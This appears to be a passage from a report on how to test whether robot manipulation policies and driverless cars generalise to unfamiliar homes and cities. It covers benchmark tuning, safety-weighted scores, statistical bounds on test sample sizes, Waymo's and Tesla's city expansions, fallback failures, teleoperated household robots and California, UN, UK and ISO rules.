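Even the same simulator can give different results on different computers. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, reran the winning policy from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge with its published weights and seeds. On three of the 50 tasks, their scores differed from the official ones by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect the cause is slight variation in how the simulator draws light and shadow. With only ten attempts at each task, a few changed outcomes can change a score a lot.

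### Tuning to a public test

Once a benchmark is public, developers can adapt their policies to it. X Square Robot warns that a team could even fix the random seeds or memorise particular scenes. An honest team can also get an inflated score by publishing the best of many versions of a policy. If it tests 50 versions 100 times each, and all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, the best will score about 61 per cent by luck.

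Organisers can reduce this problem by keeping the final test hidden, as the BEHAVIOR Challenge does, or by generating new scenes for each test. X2Real supplies training data from a plain green-screen booth and tests policies elsewhere. The best policy succeeded in 53.9 per cent of attempts in conditions like those in training, and in 34.3 per cent when the objects, layouts and surroundings changed.

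Memorising old scenes doesn't help a system in new ones, but developers can still tune it to features that all of a generator's scenes share. This is another reason to hold the final test in places from a different source.

### Damage on the way to a good score

BEHAVIOR's main score depends only on the state of things at the end. Suppose a robot puts three appliances in a cabinet, dropping the mixer on the way, but leaves the door open. It has met three of the task's four conditions and scores 0.75, the same as if it had never dropped the mixer.

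Rasouli and colleagues argue that this exaggerates how ready robots are for homes. Their alternative gives credit for a condition only if the robot also handled the object safely:

**safe score = (1 ÷ N) × Σᵢ gᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ**

N is the number of conditions. For each condition, g is 1 if the robot met it, p is 1 if the robot left the object upright where that matters, and h is 1 if the robot did not drop or mishandle the object. The mixer now scores 0, so the robot's overall score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

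The researchers reran the top two policies from 2025 on 20 tasks. The winner's average score fell from 0.256 to 0.239 and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173. In the kitchen task with the appliances, the runner-up's score fell from 0.200 to 0.050. The drops in the averages are small partly because the robots completed so little, and the formula can only deduct points that a robot has earned. The winner mishandled objects in 17 of the 20 tasks.

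A second version of the score adds points for other objects, such as a chopping board, that stay where they should. A robot can therefore earn points by doing nothing. The winning policy scored 0.389 even though it met none of the conditions for cooking cabbage.

A simpler solution is to report success and safety separately. *MANIGUARD* (2026) sorts attempts into four groups: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. A robot could still look safe by never touching anything, so *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked how often this happened. In 70 of its 81 combinations of policy and test, the robot had touched something in every safe failure. In the other 11, the robot had touched nothing in at most 7.2 per cent of safe failures.

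These scores still exclude any damage that the simulator does not model. Most objects in BEHAVIOR are rigid, so a dropped plate cannot shatter. Rasouli and colleagues also count only objects that belong to the task, so a robot could knock over an unrelated vase without lowering its score.

### Comparisons on real robots

Simulated homes leave out whatever their makers did not think of or record, such as a drawer that sticks in damp weather. Developers can add the sticking drawer only after they discover it in a real home.

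*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare policies on real robots in many different scenes. Testers at seven universities used the same type of robot arm. A central server gave each tester two policies without identifying them. The tester chose any scene and task, ran both policies from nearly the same starting arrangement, scored them and recorded which was better.

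The server then turns these preferences into a ranking. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

**chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))**

If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73 per cent of comparisons. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for each task's difficulty, because a comparison provides little information if both policies nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

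RoboArena's testers collected 612 pairwise comparisons between seven policies. As a reference, they also ran the other five policies on every task, making 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking from the pairs matched this reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The check favours RoboArena because the pairs and the reference ranking came from the same scenes and tasks. Still, a wider range of scenes plausibly gives a better ranking of policies meant for general use.

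A policy can win most of its RoboArena comparisons and still fail at most chores, so a buyer cannot use the results to tell how often a robot will succeed at home. The testers choose the tasks, which might not be the ones a family would choose, and the arm stands on a table and cannot move itself around a home. Letting testers choose the scenes also makes it hard to vary one factor at a time, which is easy in simulation. Atreya and colleagues add that developers could eventually tune their policies to this test too.

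### How many homes a test needs

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes. Suppose a robot passes in all three homes of such a test, where passing means, say, completing at least eight of ten attempts. If the robot would fail in a share p of all homes, its chance of passing in n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

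**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For three homes, this gives 1 − 0.368 = 63 per cent. A robot that fails in 63 per cent of homes would pass in all three about one time in 20, so passing the test does not confidently rule out a failure rate that high.

| Homes tested, all passed | Upper bound on share of homes where the robot fails |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

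To show that the robot fails in fewer than 5 per cent of homes, a developer therefore needs to test it in 59 homes without a failure. Even a robot that fails in only 2 per cent of homes has just a 30 per cent chance of passing this test. If the developer decided in advance to allow one failure, the test would need 93 homes to give the same assurance, and that robot's chance of passing would rise only to 44 per cent.

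The calculation assumes that the test homes are a random sample of the homes where customers will use the robot. If the developer tests only in volunteers' homes near its office, the bound applies only to similar homes.

### Ten attempts in one home

Ten attempts in each of three homes make 30 attempts, but they give less information than one attempt in each of 30 homes. If a kitchen's drawer handle is too thin for the gripper, all ten attempts there will probably fail for the same reason. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

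**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

**effective number of attempts = total attempts ÷ design effect**

Here m is the number of attempts in each home, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a home. ρ is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every attempt in a home has the same result.

The invented robot at the start of this report succeeded 85, 80, 75, 70 and 40 per cent of the time in five unseen kitchens. The variance between those rates is 0.025, and the variance of a single attempt with a 70 per cent chance of success is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Their ratio, ρ, is about 0.12. With ten attempts per home, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.12 = 2.08, so 30 attempts are worth about 14 independent ones.

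If homes differ more and ρ is 0.3, the 30 attempts give only as much information as about 8 independent ones. Making 100 attempts in each of the same three homes would raise that to just under 10. The extra 270 attempts would add less information than one attempt in each of two new homes.

Simulated tests have the same problem. RoboCasa365's 2,500 training kitchens share 50 floor plans. If the floor plan determines whether a robot can reach the sink, testing in all of them gives closer to 50 independent results than 2,500.

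### Stretching a small number of real homes

Simulation can help a developer learn more from each real home tested. Sedlacek and colleagues mention SureSim, a method that combines a few real tests with many simulated ones. The basic idea is to measure the simulator's error and subtract it.

Suppose a developer has simulated copies of 1,000 randomly chosen homes, and the robot succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts in them. The developer also tests the robot in 20 of the real homes, again chosen at random. It succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts in those homes and 75 per cent in their copies. The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by 15 points in these 20 homes, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 real homes is 70 − 15 = 55 per cent.

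How much this helps depends on r, here the correlation across homes between simulated and real success rates. With the best weighting of the correction, n real homes give about as precise an average as n ÷ (1 − r²) homes would without a simulator. The 20 homes would therefore give the precision of about 68 if r were 0.84, but only about 24 if r were 0.4. X2Real's 0.84 can't be used here because it was measured across tasks in one setting, not across homes.

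### Miles without a death

For self-driving cars, the rarest and worst failures need far larger tests. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With 95 per cent confidence, the distance is

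**miles = −ln(0.05) ÷ death rate = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million**

At two million miles a week, NHTSA's estimate for Waymo's fleet in 2025, this would take more than two and a half years. Cars with half the death rate of human driving would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving those miles without a death. If one death occurred, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

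The calculation treats every mile as equally informative, but miles driven in the same city tend to be similar, as do attempts in the same home. Hundreds of millions of miles in Phoenix would reveal little about how a car handles snow in Boston. A major software update can also make earlier miles less relevant, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

Driving 275 million simulated miles is no substitute, because a death-free result would apply only to the simulator's streets and traffic. Simulation is more useful for measuring how a car handles a particular danger. The overall rate of serious crashes is a sum over situations:

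**crashes per mile = Σ (how often a situation occurs per mile × chance of a crash when it occurs)**

Suppose a child steps out in front of a car once every 200,000 miles, and the car hits the child in 2 of 10,000 simulated cases. That comes to one such crash per billion miles, far too rare to measure on the road. A developer could rerun the 10,000 simulated cases after every software update to check whether the new version brakes later than the old one.

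The developer still needs real driving to find out how often children step out, and real braking tests to check that the simulated car stops in the right distance. The sum also leaves out situations nobody thought to list. If the list doesn't include a police traffic break, the estimated crash rate will be the same whether the car waits behind the police or tries to overtake them, as a Waymo car did on Interstate 280.

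## How do operators and regulators limit the risk in unfamiliar places?

Operators limit the risk by restricting where a machine may work, supervising its early trips and giving it ways to stop or signal for help. Regulators require some of these precautions. But neither California's permit rules for driverless cars nor the main international safety standard for household robots requires a test in places that the developer kept out of the training data.

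### What a permit allows

A developer that applies to the California DMV for a self-driving car permit has to describe its operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive. It needs new approval before it expands the area where they operate. To charge for driverless rides, it also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the CPUC, sets out the domain that the DMV approved for the company on 21 November 2025:

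| Condition | Approved domain |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | One mapped region in Northern California and one in Southern California |

The area has grown in stages. In 2022 it covered San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The DMV added part of Los Angeles in January 2024 and San José in March 2025. On the latest maps, the area includes Sacramento and extends south to the Mexican border.

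This domain does not reliably indicate how well the cars drive in it. It included the freeways and heavy rain in which Waymo's cars later failed. It also included San Diego, where Waymo had not yet prepared a service. Two weeks before the approval, Streetsblog California's *San Diego Is Latest California City to Welcome Waymo* (2025) reported that the company planned to begin mapping the city's streets.

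Waymo sets narrower limits than regulators require. It can keep some or all of its cars away from certain areas or road features, or restrict them at certain hours or in certain weather, as it did during the San Francisco storm in November 2026. In San Diego it served about 83 square miles that autumn, a small part of the area it had permission to use. The company can change these limits within minutes, which is useful in a flood, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has chosen them well.

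### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo goes through roughly the same steps in each new city:

1. People drive a small fleet by hand, and Waymo makes a detailed map of the streets.
2. The cars drive themselves with a specialist on board, who reports anything unusual about local driving. Engineers also test the software in a virtual replica of the city.
3. Waymo compares the cars' driving with a baseline and adjusts the software to local conditions where necessary.
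4. The cars drive with nobody at the wheel and carry only employees.
5. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list, and later opens the service to everyone.

The first two steps come from Waymo (2023) and the third from Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). Airports and freeways often come later. In Dallas, for example, Waymo planned driverless freeway tests as the last step before offering freeway rides to the public.

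The map records permanent features of the road, so the software can concentrate on things that move. According to Waymo (2020), the car is supposed to detect a closure that is missing from the map and adjust to it. The freeway incidents of 2026 show that it does not always do so.

Waymo collects data in a city before carrying passengers there, so the city is no longer unseen when the service starts. Wayve prepared less locally for its 90-city tour but had a person ready to take over. Waymo's service is therefore evidence that its cars can drive alone after local preparation, but not that they could do so without it.

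### Do later cities take less time?

Waymo reached 10 metropolitan areas in February 2026, when it opened in four cities at once (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). By early September the total was 14 (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026), and Las Vegas followed in mid-September (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, 2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) gives 15 cities for November, although the count of 13 operating areas mentioned earlier dates from the same month.

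The table shows how quickly nine of these cities moved through the last steps.

| City | Driverless driving began | First public riders | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| Orlando | Winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Dallas, Houston | Winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| San Antonio | Winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
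| San Diego, Tampa | Summer 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Denver, Las Vegas | Summer 2026 | September 2026 | Still had a waiting list in October |

These launches were much faster than the one in San Francisco, where employees began taking driverless rides in March 2022 and the service opened to everyone 27 months later, in June 2024. San Diego and Tampa took about three months. On 8 July 2026, Waymo wrote in *From the road* (2026), its series of short posts, that driverless driving would "soon begin" in the four newest cities. All four had public riders within ten weeks.

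We would expect this if the software generalised better with each city. Waymo says the local differences it has to adjust for "are becoming fewer with every city". But the company could also have become faster by hiring more staff, building more cars or repeating a familiar procedure.

Launch times differed between cities in the same year, which suggests that they depend on more than the software. Waymo took its first public riders in Orlando and San Antonio on the same day, but it opened to everyone after about two months in Orlando and about eight in San Antonio. Waymo suspended service in San Antonio, Houston and Dallas that spring because of flooding, which may have contributed to the delay.

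Permits also affect when a service can start. Waymo asked the CPUC to approve its San Diego service on 28 January 2026 and received approval on 14 August, 28 weeks later. A similar request in 2024 had taken six weeks. In Baltimore, Waymo began driving its cars manually in December 2025, but *From the road* (2025) explained that the company still had to work with Maryland officials on a legal route to a driverless service. A long wait there would therefore not show that the cars drive poorly on Baltimore's streets.

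It is also unclear when preparation began, because Waymo sometimes returns to cities it visited years earlier, and by 2020 it had worked in more than 25 American cities. A better measure would be how often the specialist had to take over during the first thousand miles in each city, before engineers used local data to adjust the software. If that number fell with each new city, on streets of similar difficulty, it would be strong evidence of generalisation.

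### An operator that relies less on maps

Tesla's driverless taxis use cameras, without the kind of detailed map that Waymo makes. The service began in Austin in June 2025. By November 2026, Tesla was running cars without a human supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and cars with a supervisor in the San Francisco Bay Area.

A car that does not need a detailed map can start work in a new city sooner, and an outdated map cannot mislead it. But a good map lets the car check its own perception. If the cameras detect two lanes where the map shows three, either the road has changed or the car has misread it, and in both cases it should drive more cautiously.

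Tesla had driven about 3.3 million miles without a supervisor by October 2026, less than Waymo's fleet drove in a week that spring. If Tesla's cars had a fault as rare as the one behind Waymo's school-bus citations, about once per 1.2 million miles, it would have shown up only about three times. Tesla has shown that it can open cities quickly with less mapping, but its mileage is too small to show whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's there.

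### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

Waymo designs its cars to reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a safe place, when they meet conditions outside their domain. The car first has to detect that it has left its domain. Heavy snow is fairly easy to detect, but the car may have no rule for recognising a junction unlike any in its training data when the junction is well inside the approved area and the weather is good.

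Developers can add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each scene is. One approach compares the scene with stored examples, as RoCA does when it estimates its uncertainty. Another trains several copies of a policy from different starting points and measures how much their outputs differ. Five copies might plan paths that end within 20 centimetres of one another on an ordinary street but three metres apart at a strange junction. However, if the copies all learned the same misleading cue from the same data, their paths will be similar but wrong.

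The developer then has to choose a threshold above which the machine responds. Suppose it scores 999 ordinary scenes from cities where the cars already work, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If the next ordinary scene comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so

**chance of a false alarm = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1 per cent**

Scenes in a new city come from a different distribution. Unfamiliar shopfronts and road signs could raise the scores of harmless streets, and the false-alarm rate might jump from 1 to 8 per cent. The developer can raise the threshold during supervised driving, but this will also let through more of the dangerous scenes. The developer therefore needs examples of scenes in which the policy failed, as well as ordinary ones.

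Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can be too high, because dangerous scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is dangerous and the detector catches 95 per cent of them. In a million scenes, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, or about 105 false alarms for each correct one. A taxi that stopped at every alarm would stop too often to be useful.

A graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. The car can slow down slightly at a low threshold, ask a remote operator for advice at a higher one and stop only at the highest. A needless stop can block a street, whereas slowing down delays the car by a few seconds.

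A detector of this kind would help little when the car mishandles a familiar scene, such as a stopped school bus. The developer also has to test whether the machine responds correctly after detecting a problem. In the April flood, the Waymo car detected the problem but did not respond correctly.

### When the fallback does harm

False alarms can cause crashes. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash of a test car from the company Pony.AI. A diagnostic check wrongly flagged a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location. The self-driving system switched off, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

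A response that is usually sensible can be wrong in an unusual scene. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the person about six metres. Pulling over after a collision normally protects other traffic, but here the car should have stayed still.

Stopping also causes problems for other people. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the traffic signals went dark and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo later updated the software.

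Many of the cars had sent requests to remote staff to confirm what they should do at the dark signals, and Waymo said that the requests created a backlog. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Eight or nine remote staff can keep up. If a power cut makes every car send a request every ten minutes, the company needs 100. A new kind of event can affect every car in a city at once, so a company that plans for the average number of requests will have too few staff during such an event.

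California distinguishes remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the car advice or a new goal. Waymo's remote workers, some of them in the Philippines, are assistants, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo therefore avoids having people steer a car over a connection that might fail. But if the software has misinterpreted the scene, it may also reject good advice.

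California's regulations, adopted in April 2026, require both kinds of remote operator to hold a driving licence and be able to immobilise the car. Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. These rules should shorten blockages, but cars will still have to stop when they cannot continue.

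### NEO and remote control in the home

A household robot also needs a safe fallback, and stopping is not always one. A robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil may be more dangerous than one that puts the pan down. A two-legged robot can fall over if it cuts its power.

A person can take over remotely when a robot cannot do a job. The robotics company 1X offered this with NEO, a two-legged household robot, when it began taking orders in October 2025. The company planned its first American deliveries for 2026.

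At NEO's launch, 1X said the robot could open doors, fetch objects and switch off lights by itself. For a chore it had not learned, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee controlled the robot through a virtual-reality headset. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, an employee controlled it for every chore she saw. Loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes.

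A remote operator can make the robot useful in an unfamiliar home before its policy works there. But a buyer could easily mistake the operator's skill for the robot's. To measure generalisation, a tester would have to count only the chores that NEO finished without help, and report how often an operator took over.

The subscription price also limits how much operator help 1X can afford to give. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the $499 monthly fee pays for about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, before covering the cost of the robot. The company therefore has a strong reason to make NEO do more by itself, and it can use recordings of its operators at work as training data.

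Those recordings come from inside people's homes. 1X said that operators would need the owner's approval to take control, and that owners could put rooms off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view. These controls help, but blurring people does not hide a letter on the table or medicines by the bed. It can also make the operator's work less safe, for instance by hiding what a toddler is holding.

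A robot will probably need more remote help in a less familiar home, so a stranger will see more of that home. An owner who refuses remote sessions gets more privacy, but the robot will do fewer chores or attempt some that it is likely to get wrong.

### What the rules require

Rules can require a developer to show that its machine is safe without requiring evidence that it generalises. The table compares four sets of rules.

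| Rules | Main evidence | Do they require tests in places kept out of development? |
|---|---|---|
| California's regulations of April 2026 | Supervised test miles and the developer's own certifications | No |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | Safety audit, track tests and a road test | No, but the testing body chooses the route |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Not in the Act itself |
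| ISO 13482:2014, for personal care robots | Risk assessment and checks on safety measures | No |

In California, an ordinary car now has to cover 50,000 test miles with a driver on board before its developer can get a driverless permit. The Assembly's summary mentions no minimum number of cities or streets. The distance is also short. Even if a car completed it without a serious failure, such failures could still happen as often as once every 16,700 miles, at 95 per cent confidence (50,000 ÷ 3.0). By March 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving four million miles a week, or 50,000 miles about every two hours.

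Before these rules, the DMV could respond to a problem only by suspending or revoking a permit. Now it can also reduce the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or require a person in the car. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips, for example, left the rest of the service running. A company can ask the DMV to lift such a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. That would be a good time for the DMV to ask for results from new scenes.

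California also no longer requires companies to report every disengagement, meaning that a test driver takes over or the system switches itself off. Companies must instead report hard braking during tests, takeovers after system failures and driverless cars becoming immobilised. These categories might not cover a test driver taking over because a working system misread an unfamiliar junction, although such takeovers would show how well a car generalises.

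The definition of immobilisation is also narrow. It covers only a car that cannot continue until somebody collects it or drives it, at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then continues on a remote assistant's advice would not count, so many of the 1,593 stops during the power cut may not have qualified.

Local bodies have little influence over where the cars go. San Diego's transit authority protested against Waymo's expansion, partly because stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, which was a reasonable worry given what had happened in San Francisco. The CPUC's staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that their own review covered only the passenger safety plan, so the worry about stalled cars did not affect the approval.

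UN Regulation 157 is closer to a held-out test. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, and countries that apply it can approve a vehicle for sale based on a safety audit and tests. The independent body that runs the road test chooses the route, so the manufacturer can't pick its best stretch of motorway. But the route may still be in the training data, unless the body asks for a list of training locations and avoids them. The UN has also been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. An assessor could reasonably expect that case to include results from unseen places.

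Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers can cope with an unfamiliar town, so a regulator could read the standard as requiring vehicles to generalise. But the Act leaves the tests to later rules, and the government does not plan to have the full system in place until 2027. A separate permit scheme allows passenger services to start earlier. Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but in the middle of that month Popa found that it did not yet have a permit.

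Household robots do not need anything like a city permit. To meet ISO 13482, a voluntary standard that covers robots such as mobile servants, manufacturers must identify hazards, reduce them and check that the protective measures work. The hazards include wrong decisions by the robot, so a manufacturer should consider what happens if it mistakes a glass vase for a plastic bottle. But the standard does not specify how many homes a robot should be tested in or how often it may fail in unfamiliar ones. A robot with a well-tested emergency stop and a gentle grip could still fail at most of its chores in the buyer's kitchen.
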